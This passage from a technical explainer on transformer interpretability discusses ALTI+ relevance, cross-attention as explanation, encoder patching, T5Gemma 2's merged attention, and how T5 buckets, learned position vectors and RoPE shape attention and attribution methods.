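The source's total share depends strongly on the number of layers. If every layer took 30% from the encoder and 70% from the prefix, the source's share would be $1-0.7^l$ after $l$ layers, or 51% after two and 88% after six. A high source share therefore means little by itself, and it is safer to compare sentences within the same model.

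Ferrando and colleagues studied a six-layer German-to-English model and a multilingual model with 12 layers and 418 million parameters. They made the first model hallucinate (write fluent text unrelated to the source) by inserting an "unknown" token into the output prefix. In these translations, the source's share of the influence on the output dropped sharply. In the multilingual model, this share was also much lower when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The team suggests that an unfamiliar target language disturbs the decoder much as the inserted token did, but they did not test this directly.

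Researchers have also used ALTI+ to track models during training. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) does this for speech translation. It also describes an earlier finding that text translation models rely increasingly on the prefix during one phase of training and increasingly on the source during another.

ALTI+ ignores the feed-forward blocks and the final softmax, so it explains the vector behind a prediction but not why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. Its formulas also assume post-norm. For T5, which uses pre-norm, the residual vector would enter the sum unnormalised, and only the attention terms would need to be scaled by the normalisation.

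### Cross-attention as evidence

A cross-attention map does not reliably show which source words produced an output word, although it appears to. Its weights can go to tokens that contribute nothing, as in self-attention, and its columns stand for encoder vectors instead of words.

In Ferrando's models, a source word supplied only 41% (German to English) or 47% (multilingual) of the encoder's final vector at its own position, and the rest came from other words. A cross-attention weight of 0.6 on the position of "party" therefore applies to a mixture in which "party" may be the largest part but not the majority.

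The team also compared the fifth layer of the German-to-English model with human judgements of which words correspond in 508 sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 47.7% for raw attention weights, 41.4% for the lengths of the weighted vectors and 38.8% for the cross-attention shares of ALTI+. Much of the raw attention went to the token that ends the source. In nearly every layer, the more weight this token received, the more of the block's output came from the residual connection. Like BERT's separator, the end token seems to serve as a no-op that allows a head to ignore the source when the target prefix is enough to predict the next token, for example the last piece of a word.

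*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) finds that attention weights largely explain a translation model's predictions even where they fail as word alignments. It argues that a poor alignment can still be a good explanation, because words other than the dictionary equivalent may help the model predict a translation.

Cross-attention can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) uses it to check whether a generated description mentions every required fact, such as a game's title and genre, and finds very similar patterns in fine-tuned T5 and BART. Since T5 is pre-norm and BART is post-norm, the placement of normalisation doesn't seem to determine these patterns.

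The most detailed recent test concerns speech. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention with the effects of 20,000 random deletions from each recording's sound spectrum. They then repeated the test by setting encoder output vectors to zero, which takes the encoder's mixing out of the comparison. The table gives the correlation with each set of effects, after averaging attention over all heads and layers:

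| Model and task | Deleting sound | Deleting encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, English transcription | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 878 million, English transcription | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 878 million, Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 878 million, English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 878 million, Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.63 |

In the smallest model, no single head had a correlation above 0.52, and the first two layers had correlations below 0.2 even when averaged over heads. Researchers who pick one head to illustrate a point are therefore likely to get a worse explanation than they would by averaging over heads.

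Papi's team concludes that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but this treats the correlations as shares. The proportion of variation that a straight-line relationship explains is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%. By that standard, cross-attention accounts for roughly 24 to 40% of the variation in the effects of deleting sound, and 27 to 57% when encoder vectors are deleted instead. Some of the rest is error in the deletion scores. However, the attention weights took only minutes to compute for the whole test set, whereas the deletions took from 27 hours to eight days.

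### Patching across the boundary

Patching the encoder's output is a stronger intervention than patching one position in GPT-2. The encoder runs once, and the decoder uses the same vectors in every layer at every step. For an output of ten tokens, one altered vector in T5-base enters 120 cross-attention computations. Most software stores the keys and values from the first step, so the patch has to be made before that step.

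Suppose we replace the encoder's vector at "party" with the one from a sentence about a trial, and "inviting" becomes less likely. To interpret this result, it helps to keep the output prefix fixed. Otherwise the patch may also change "for" to another word, which would affect everything after it, and the measured change would combine the two effects. It also helps to compare the result with a patch of all the encoder's vectors at once. Because the decoder has no other access to the source, the full patch shows the total effect of changing it, and the patch at "party" shows what that single vector contributes.

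The single vector can have a small effect even when the word "party" is important, because the encoder has copied information about the word to other positions. To test the word, a researcher can change it in the input or patch its position at the bottom of the encoder. To find out when the decoder uses the word, it is better to patch the output of one cross-attention block at one decoder position, since that patch affects only the current step and later ones.

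*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) patched the attention heads of an encoder-decoder one at a time. Cross-attention heads usually had the largest effect on the answer, although decoder self-attention also mattered on some tasks. Glazer and colleagues used a partial version on Whisper,

$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{reference}}$$

with white noise as the reference recording. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary patching, and smaller values disturb the model less.

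Every step depends on the encoder's output, so changing it can alter the model's overall behaviour. Whisper often writes plausible sentences for recordings that contain no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) altered the encoder's activations along features associated with these hallucinations. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The hallucination rate on non-speech recordings fell from 72.6% to 14.1% in the small version of Whisper and from 86.9% to 27.3% in the large one, with a slight loss of accuracy on real speech. The encoder's activations therefore strongly influence whether the decoder invents text.

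### When self-attention and cross-attention merge

T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder from Google DeepMind, no longer has a separate cross-attention sublayer. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) built it from Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, and describe the change in *T5Gemma 2*. Each decoder layer joins its own normalised vectors $X$ and the encoder's output $H$ into one list and attends to both together:

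$$K=[X;H]\,W_K,\qquad V=[X;H]\,W_V,\qquad \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V\,W_O$$

When the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention are merged, the mask $M$ hides later output tokens but leaves the whole source visible. In a comparison at two billion parameters per stack, merging them saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average score from 47.8 to 47.5. Keeping separate cross-attention in only one layer out of six lowered the score to 46.5, so the team rejected that option.

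The merged softmax changes the meaning of an attention map. The table uses the same four made-up scores for both designs:

| Token | Score | Separate softmaxes, as in T5 | One softmax, as in T5Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source token | 2 | 73% | 24% |
| Second source token | 1 | 27% | 9% |
| First output token | 3 | 95% | 64% |
| Second output token | 0 | 5% | 3% |

In T5, the source always receives 100% of the cross-attention, so the map can't show whether the head needed the source. In T5Gemma 2, the source receives about a third of the weight in this example, and that share can change from one output token to the next. A head that needs only the prefix can attend to it directly instead of putting unwanted weight on the end of the source, though sinks may still form elsewhere, such as at the first output token. The source's total weight is therefore easier to interpret than in T5,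 but it has the usual faults of attention weights, and the map's source columns still represent mixtures of source words.

DecoderLens needs no change for this design, since the decoder still takes $H$ as a separate input. Relevance matrices need a different update. The attention map splits into a part $\bar A_d$ for output tokens and a part $\bar A_e$ for source tokens, and a natural rule, which nobody seems to have tested, is

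$$R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+\bar A_d R^{de}+\bar A_e\bar R^{ee}$$

Interventions need more care in T5Gemma 2 than in T5. Hiding a source token in T5 shifts its cross-attention weight to other source tokens, while in T5Gemma 2 some of the weight also goes to the output prefix. T5Gemma 2 also has no cross-attention block to switch off, so the closest substitute is to set the source's value vectors to zero.

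*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about attention in T5Gemma 2. The researchers removed 80% of the image tokens after the fifth encoder layer and fine-tuned the model to answer questions about charts. The model scored 51.8 when they kept the tokens that received the most attention within the encoder, and 63.0 when a small learned gate chose the tokens from their vectors. The gate was trained on the task, so this gap doesn't measure how faithful attention is as an explanation. Choosing by attention also did much worse when they moved the removal one layer later, to the first global layer, which attends across the full input. This drop shows that which tokens attract attention depends partly on whether a layer is local or global.

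## Positional encoding

BERT and GPT-2 add position information to the vectors that enter the first layer, T5 adds it to the attention scores, and most current decoders encode it by rotating their queries and keys. Encoders and decoders can use any of these schemes. The scheme determines how easily a researcher can tell whether a head attends to a word because of its identity or its position.

### Three versions of the attention score

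BERT and GPT-2 learn one vector $p_i$ for each position and add it to the token's embedding $e_i$. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, expand the resulting attention scores in GPT-2's first layer. Let $W$ be the product of a head's query and key matrices, $b$ the product of its query bias and key matrix, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of $e_i+p_i$. Before the division by 8, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

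$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWe_j^{\top}+p_iWp_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,e_j^{\top}+b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The four terms in the first fraction compare content with content, content with position (twice) and position with position. The two terms in the second fraction depend only on the token receiving attention, so they raise the scores of some words and positions regardless of which token is attending. The key bias drops out because it adds the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output.

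This division is not exact, because the normalisation divisor $\sigma_j$ depends on both the word and the position, so the "position" terms also change with the word at $j$. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that the length of $e_j+p_j$ varies by about ±20% between words at the same position. BERT also adds a segment vector, which would make nine comparison terms and three bias terms instead of four and two.

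T5 leaves the token vectors alone and adds one learned number to each score:

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j+B_{\beta(j-i)}$$

The function $\beta$ sorts distances into 32 buckets, and $B$ holds one number per bucket for each head. In the first layer, $q_i\cdot k_j$ depends only on the two tokens, so the score is exactly this content term plus the number in $B$ for their distance.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

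$$(R_iq_i)\cdot(R_jk_j)=q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j=\sum_{m}\lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(m)}\rVert\cos\big(\varphi_m+(j-i)\,\omega_m\big)$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query's $m$-th pair to the key's before rotation, and $\omega_m=10000^{-2(m-1)/d}$ in the standard version. With heads of size $d=64$, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest needs about 47,000 tokens for a full turn. Position matters only through the distance $j-i$, as in T5, but here the distance is part of a product with the content.

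The difference is easiest to see with one pair of numbers that rotates by one radian per token. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the key for word A points the same way as the query, and the key for word B is a quarter-turn ahead of it.

| Tokens back | Score for word A | Score for word B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.28 |

The head scores word B higher than word A at distances of one and three, but lower at a distance of six. T5's bias can't cause this reversal, because at any given distance it changes both words' scores by the same amount.

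*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides all these schemes into additive ones, including GPT-2's learned vectors and T5's biases, and multiplicative ones, such as RoPE. GPT-2 and T5 still differ considerably for interpretation, because only T5 keeps position outside the normalisation.

### The bucket for a distance of 20

T5's encoder uses 16 buckets for earlier tokens and 16 for later ones. Distances below 8 each get their own bucket, and longer ones share buckets whose ranges grow logarithmically. For an earlier token at distance $n\ge8$, the bucket is

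$$\beta=\min\left(15,\ 8+\left\lfloor 8\,\frac{\ln(n/8)}{\ln(128/8)}\right\rfloor\right)$$

For $n=20$, the fraction is $0.916/2.773=0.33$. Multiplying by 8 gives 2.64, which rounds down to 2, and adding 8 gives bucket 10. A later token at the same distance falls 16 buckets higher, in bucket 26.

The decoder never attends to later tokens, so it can use all 32 buckets for earlier ones. Half of them hold single distances, and the formula for $n\ge16$ becomes

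$$\beta=\min\left(31,\ 16+\left\lfloor 16\,\frac{\ln(n/16)}{\ln(128/16)}\right\rfloor\right)$$

A distance of 20 gives $16\times0.223/2.079=1.72$, which rounds down to 1, so the decoder's bucket is 17.

These results match the code. The full function appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/ 90%* (2025), a test report for the interpretability library TransformerLens. The original in Mesh TensorFlow's *mesh_tensorflow/bert/bert.py* has the same defaults of 32 buckets and a maximum distance of 128. The T5 code in Botiverse, a chatbot library, turns on the bidirectional setting only outside the decoder.

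| | Bucket for distance 20 | Distances in that bucket | Where the last bucket starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, earlier token | 10 | 16 to 22 | 91 |
| Encoder, later token | 26 | 16 to 22 | 91 |
| Decoder | 17 | 19 and 20 | 113 |

Raffel and colleagues say that the ranges grow up to an offset of 128, beyond which all distances share one entry. By the formula, however, the sharing starts at 91 in the encoder and 113 in the decoder.

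The TransformerLens code in that report uses the bidirectional setting for both the encoder and the decoder, so a T5 decoder run through this function would use bucket 10 instead of 17 for a token 20 positions back. The bidirectional and unidirectional settings assign the same buckets to earlier tokens up to distance 8, so a test on a short output would not reveal the error.

### Reading T5's position table

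Because the softmax exponentiates scores, adding a bias is the same as multiplying by a factor. Apart from the normalising total, the attention weight is

$$\alpha_{ij}\ \propto\ e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}\times e^{\,B_{\beta(j-i)}}$$

*On Scalar Embedding of Relative Positions in Attention Models* interprets the second factor as a prior distribution over positions, which the content then updates. If a head's bias is 3 for the previous token and 0 for bucket 10, which includes the token 20 positions back, the previous token's factor is $e^3$, or about 20, times as large. The more distant token then needs a content score 3 points higher to receive equal attention. A researcher can calculate these factors from the weights without running the model on any text.

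The T5 code in MindNLP, a language-processing library, stores the table with one row per bucket and one column per head, so T5-base has only 384 numbers each in the encoder and decoder. Only differences within a column matter, since adding a constant to a whole column changes no attention weight. The encoder's row for bucket 16 is meaningless. It would represent later tokens at distance zero, which do not exist, so training never adjusts it.

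All layers share the table, so head 3 has the same biases in layer 1 and layer 12, although its query and key matrices differ. If the content scores in layer 12 are ten times as spread out as in layer 1, the same biases barely affect where that head attends. The table therefore shows which distances a column favours, but how much distance matters to a particular head also depends on its content scores. Finding those scores requires running the model or at least examining its other weights.

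The separation is also less clean after the first layer. A token's vector then contains information from its neighbours, which earlier heads selected partly by distance, so $q_i\cdot k_j$ can also depend on position. Raffel and colleagues note that a single layer cannot distinguish between distances in the last bucket, but later layers can do so by combining local information.

### GPT-2's position terms

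Kamoda and colleagues calculated GPT-2's position terms from the weights alone. The term $b\,p_j^{\top}/\sigma_j$ rises almost linearly with $j$, so it gives higher scores to later positions. Under the causal mask, these are also the visible tokens nearest the current one. The position-with-position term oscillates but is also highest near the current token. After the softmax is applied to the sum of the two terms, little of the oscillation remains, and attention falls mostly on the last few tokens.

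An attention term that rises linearly with position favours nearby tokens only if a causal mask hides the later ones. In BERT, which has no causal mask, such a term would draw attention towards the end of the text from every position. A preference for neighbours there has to come from comparing two positions, and Kamoda and colleagues cite an earlier study that found RoBERTa does this with wave-like position vectors.

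On web text, head 7's average attention from position 500 closely followed the prediction from position alone, but head 1's did not. In head 1, the position-with-position scores range from about −40 to 0, while the content scores range from about −50 to 100 and are highest between identical tokens, so they outweigh the preference for nearby tokens.

Head 7 shows how the two kinds of term combine. Its content-with-content term gives high scores to tokens that belong together. For example, "iens" scores highest with " sap" (as in "sapiens") and "Al" (as in "Aliens"), and "Jackson" scores highly with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, this term separated common word pairs from others with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The position terms favour the nearest tokens, where the other piece of a split word would be.

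Removing each of the six terms in turn showed that the two comparing content with position affected the attention weights least. GPT-2's first-layer scores are therefore close to T5's form, which adds a content term and a position term, even though GPT-2's architecture doesn't require this.

The first and last position vectors are exceptions. The first has a far higher variance than the others, so the first token has a larger divisor $\sigma_j$. Its score before normalisation is negative, so the larger divisor brings the score closer to zero and the first token receives more attention. This may contribute to an attention sink in the first layer, separately from the query-bias mechanism that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced in later layers. But as the text gets longer, nearby tokens score higher than the first. The last vector, for position 1,024, has an unusually low variance, probably because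 it had little training, as GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token. An analysis of full-length inputs should therefore leave out the final position.

### From positions to neurons

Gibson used a similar decomposition to explain what individual feed-forward units respond to. The aim was to write first-layer attention as a product, as in T5:

$$\alpha_{nj}\approx\frac{\mathrm{pos}_j\times\mathrm{content}(x_j)}{\sum_k \mathrm{pos}_k\times\mathrm{content}(x_k)}$$

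The factors $\mathrm{pos}_j$ form a positional kernel, the attention pattern that would result if every token were the same. In GPT-2, normalisation prevents an exact split between content and position, so Gibson replaced the true length of each combined vector with two estimates, one for each part. This works because position vectors are nearly perpendicular to word embeddings and their length changes slowly along the text. The approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention weight to other tokens.

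In the first layer, some heads attend to nearby tokens, some spread their attention evenly, and some have a kernel that falls off slowly with distance. Six heads in the third group also depend only weakly on content, so the denominator in the formula barely changes within a text. Gibson treated it as a constant, measured on a single calibration text. Together, the six heads therefore compute something close to a weighted average over the preceding words, and each word's effect on a given unit can be calculated from the weights.

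One unit that this method found responds to Commonwealth English. Words and word pieces such as "favour", "colour" and "isation" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "izations" lower it. The unit had not been active on the calibration text, so the method did not need a British example to find it. Across 1,000 web texts, the approximate input to such units had a median correlation of 0.95 with their actual input. The fit was worse for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the", including the Bible and computer code, because the denominators shift.

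Gibson says T5 would be "far easier" to analyse in this way because no normalisation mixes position with content. A softmax over a head's biases gives the kernel exactly. The same applies to ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance at a fixed rate. But this argument is based on the formulas, and nobody seems to have run the analysis on T5.

RoPE is harder to analyze because a head may not have a single kernel. As in the example with words A and B, a head's preference between two words can depend on where they are. Gibson suggests an extreme case in which a head looks for repeated words at even positions and does something else at odd ones. Interpretability researchers usually describe a head's function without mentioning position, a description that would be wrong for such a head. A preliminary look at the Pythia models neither ruled out such heads nor found a clear case.

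### Positional and content heads under RoPE

If the weights do not separate the influence of position from that of content, a researcher can separate them by rearranging the text. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on a given input if swapping the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged. They call it symbolic, meaning that it responds to content, if each token keeps its score wherever it is moved.

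A head can do both only if its attention is uniform. Suppose the scores for the earlier tokens are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{n-1}$. If $\delta^{\mathrm{pos}}$ and $\delta^{\mathrm{sym}}$ list how far the head departs from each definition over all $(n-1)!$ orderings, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\le\frac{\lVert\delta^{\mathrm{pos}}\rVert^2+\lVert\delta^{\mathrm{sym}}\rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)}$$

When both departures are small, the scores must be nearly equal.

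Trying every ordering of a real prompt is impossible, so the method cuts the prompt into blocks, swaps two at a time and compares the average attention on each block before and after. If two blocks had average weights of 0.9 and 0.1 before the swap, a perfectly positional head still has 0.9 and 0.1 in those positions afterward, while a perfectly symbolic head has 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. In this example, a head that perfectly matches one pattern has a similarity of 0.22 to the other. A head with equal weights on both blocks matches both patterns perfectly, in line with the theorem.

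The main test prompt listed 256 people with their favourite colours and asked about one of them. In Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, symbolic heads relied on slowly rotating pairs, and positional heads relied on moderately fast ones. Slow pairs suit symbolic heads because a pair that barely turns over the length of the prompt produces almost the same score at every distance. The fastest pairs gave high scores for both kinds of behaviour and nearly uniform attention. When small models were trained with access to only some frequencies, those limited to slow pairs did poorly on a task about positions and those limited to fast pairs did poorly on a task about symbols, so the link is causal at least in those models.

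A head's label applies to only one prompt. In deeper layers, the label also reflects more than the head's attention calculation, because swapping blocks of the input changes what the earlier layers compute, and so changes the vectors that reach the head as well as their order.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, needs no prompt. The score splits into a part that would remain without rotation and a part that the rotation adds:

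$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j+x_i^{\top}\underbrace{W_Q^{\top}\big(R_\Delta-I\big)W_K}_{P(\Delta)}\,x_j$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance. The measure $\rho$ averages the squared size of the second matrix relative to the first over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's maximum length:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top}W_K\rVert_F^2}$$

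For a head that uses a single pair of numbers with no preferred direction in its weights, each term is $2-2\cos(\omega\Delta)$. At a distance of 1,024, this term is 0.02 for the slowest pair in a head of size 64 and can be as high as 4 for a fast pair. Heads with low $\rho$ are therefore the ones that rely on slow pairs, where Urrutia and colleagues found the symbolic heads.

Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, one that finds an earlier copy of the current word and attends to what came after it. The correlations ran from −0.55 to −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the ten strongest induction heads were always in the lowest 30% by $\rho$. Although an induction head attends to the *next* word, it normally only has to match content, because an earlier head has already copied each word's identity to the position after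 it.

A head with $\rho=0$ cannot use distance directly over the tested range. A high $\rho$ shows only that the head could use distance, because $\rho$ does not account for the inputs the head receives. The experiments cover models without query and key biases. An attempt to use $\rho$ to extend a model's context gave mixed results. Rescaling positions in only half of the heads did less damage than rescaling them in all heads, but Mistral-7B's perplexity still rose from 5.44 to 130 on texts of 4,096 tokens.

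### Where a model stores position

Gu and colleagues found that RoPE can concentrate the processing of positional information in very few heads. They trained six-layer decoders to find two marked words in a random sequence and report the distance between them. With RoPE, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. Applying rotation to only one or two heads worked nearly as well as applying it to all of them. The task was artificial and required only one positional skill, so a language model trained on ordinary text may well use more heads to process position.

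RoPE reached 92.6% accuracy on this task, while a model with no positional encoding reached 3.5%. T5's scheme also failed, because its bias depends on the distance from the attending token, and the task requires the distance between two other tokens that the model must first identify. Multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that gives each head one rotated part and one unrotated part, reached 88.3% without depending on any single head. It might also be easier to interpret, since each attention score is the sum of one term with rotation and one without.

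A second experiment removed the added position vectors from the residual stream. In models without RoPE, this did more harm in every layer than removing random vectors of the same length. In models that also had RoPE, the difference disappeared after layer 2. A probe for position may therefore succeed in GPT-2's residual stream and fail in Llama's, although both models use word order. Llama applies RoPE's rotation inside each attention block, so a probe on the residual stream can't detect it.

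*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) tracked both kinds of head through the training of a model with twelve layers and one head per layer. In one task, numbers specified how many steps the model should jump back, and in the other, letters specified which earlier letter it should jump to. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number task required both kinds of head, while the letter task required only symbolic ones.

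The two mechanisms differ in how well they handle longer texts. The team built a minimal head for each task and bounded the gap between its highest and second-highest scores at length $n$. If $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $\omega$ the angle between neighbouring letters,

$$\text{numbers: }\ \min\Big(1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{letters: }\ 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta)$$

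The angles measured in the trained models give bounds at $n=100$ of 0.002 for numbers and 0.13 for letters. Consistent with these bounds, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length, while the number model failed soon after leaving its training range.

Results were similar on one-step versions of the tasks in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without reasoning. At 100 tokens, accuracy was above 65% for letters and below 10% for numbers. But the researchers could not inspect these models' attention heads, and the models may have trouble counting back many places for other reasons, such as how the tokenizer splits the sequence.

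### Relevance scores for positions

The relevance methods described earlier give each token one score. Bakish and colleagues argue that the input to a transformer is really a set of pairs, each made of a token and its position, and that both halves should receive relevance. For a model with $K$ layers, their input at position $i$ is

$$\big(E_i,\ (P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K})\big)$$

where $E_i$ is the token's embedding and $P_{i,k}$ is the positional information used in layer $k$. BERT and GPT-2 add position only once, so they need a single $P_i$. The rule for the sum $z_i=E_i+P_i$ divides the relevance of each entry in proportion to the two parts:

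$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{E_i+P_i+\epsilon}$$

If an entry is 0.3 in the embedding and 0.1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the embedding gets 1.5 of that relevance and the position vector gets 0.5.

Their first lemma shows that ignoring the position vectors breaks conservation, meaning the scores no longer add up to the output. This is because the total relevance of the inputs is $\sum(R(E_i)+R(P_i))$, so a method that reports only $R(E_i)$ omits $\sum R(P_i)$. In DeiT, an image transformer with learned position vectors, the omitted part was 17% of the total in the smallest model, 22% in the middle one and 9% in the largest.

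The lemma doesn't affect methods that score the combined vector $z_i$. The two parts add up to $R(z_i)$, so each token's score already includes position. The new rule makes it possible to separate the two parts for BERT or GPT-2.

RoPE has no position vector to score. Here the method builds on AttnLRP and treats each rotation matrix as an input. Each matrix receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

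$$R(R_{i,k})=\tfrac12R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_i)$$

To get one score per token, it then adds up the positive entries for the embedding and for every layer's rotation.

The table shows results for the test that introduces tokens in order of relevance. Each cell gives the area under the output curve (higher is better), then the area under the error curve (lower is better).

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
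|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779, 7.6 | 0.771, 6.8 | 0.796, 6.5 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803, 8.1 | 0.788, 3.9 | 0.806, 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365, 66.4 | 0.374, 61.0 | 0.377, 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559, 41.7 | 0.557, 40.5 | 0.562, 40.5 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP in every row, mostly by small margins. Surprisingly, the position scores alone do about as well as AttnLRP and twice have the lowest error. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier methods overlooked an important signal. But under RoPE, a position score is computed from the relevance of queries and keys, which depend on the words, so a token whose key matters a lot because of its meaning will also get a high position score. The good results for position alone therefore don't show that the models relied on where the words were.

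Part of the gain may come from keeping only positive entries. Removing this step and the separate scores for each layer lowered the result for LLaMA 2 from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP. Dropping the negative entries also breaks the conservation that motivated the method. For example, if an entry with a relevance of 1 is the sum of 0.3 from the embedding and −0.2 from the position vector, the rule assigns them 3 and −2, and the final score keeps only the 3.

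According to another of the paper's lemmas, standard rules can miss position completely. Its example is a small ALiBi model in which the words have no influence and standard LRP gives every token a score of zero. However, the proof leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights sum to one. Since every token in the example has the same value vector, the output would then be constant and the zero scores would be correct.

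The language experiments cover only decoders from the LLaMA family, which all use RoPE, so they don't test the rule for added vectors on BERT or GPT-2. On DeiT, the combined method outlined objects better and did better in tests that removed the least relevant image patches first, but it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first.

Bakish and colleagues describe T5's bias but give no rule for propagating relevance through it. Their ALiBi rule suggests dividing the relevance of a score between $q_i\cdot k_j$ and $B_{\beta(j-i)}$ in proportion to their sizes. In T5, however, adding a constant to all of a head's biases would change this division without changing the model's output. Centring each column of the bias table first would at least make the result reproducible. The bias's share of the relevance could then stay with the bucket, as a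 score for "20 tokens back", instead of being divided between the two tokens.

### What deletion does to positions

Deleting a word to measure its importance also changes the positions of the words after it. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", removing "inviting" moves the six later words one place earlier. BERT and GPT-2 then give those words different position vectors, so the change in output reflects both the loss of "inviting" and the shift in position.

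In T5 and RoPE models, the relative distance between words on the same side of the gap doesn't change. "Party" is still two words before "week", and "Thank" is still one word before "you". Only distances across the gap shrink, so "you" and "me" go from three words apart to two. If each word is one token, the nine remaining words form 36 pairs, of which 18 are the same distance apart as before and 18 are one token closer.

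In longer texts, a one-position change in distance often leaves T5's position bias unchanged. If a deletion brings two tokens from 20 positions apart to 19, the bias stays the same because both distances share a bucket in the encoder and in the decoder. With RoPE, the same change rotates the fastest pair of dimensions by 57 degrees and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree. Deletion should therefore disturb positional heads more than symbolic ones, apart from the effect of the missing word itself.

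When a researcher deletes the first word of a GPT-2 input, the second word receives the first position vector and becomes the attention sink. The measured effect then combines the loss of the first word with the second word's change into a sink. A start token at the front of every version of the text avoids this, as it does in BERT.

A researcher can also remove a word without changing the positions of the other words, either by blocking all attention to it, as You et al. did in BERT, or, if the word is one token long, by replacing it with a mask token. Both methods have the drawbacks described earlier.

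In GPT-2 and BERT, a researcher can measure the effect of the shift separately by keeping every word but giving each one after "inviting" the position vector of the place before it. "Inviting" and "me" then share the fourth position. If this change alone alters the output nearly as much as deleting "inviting" did, the deletion is weak evidence of how the word itself affects the output.
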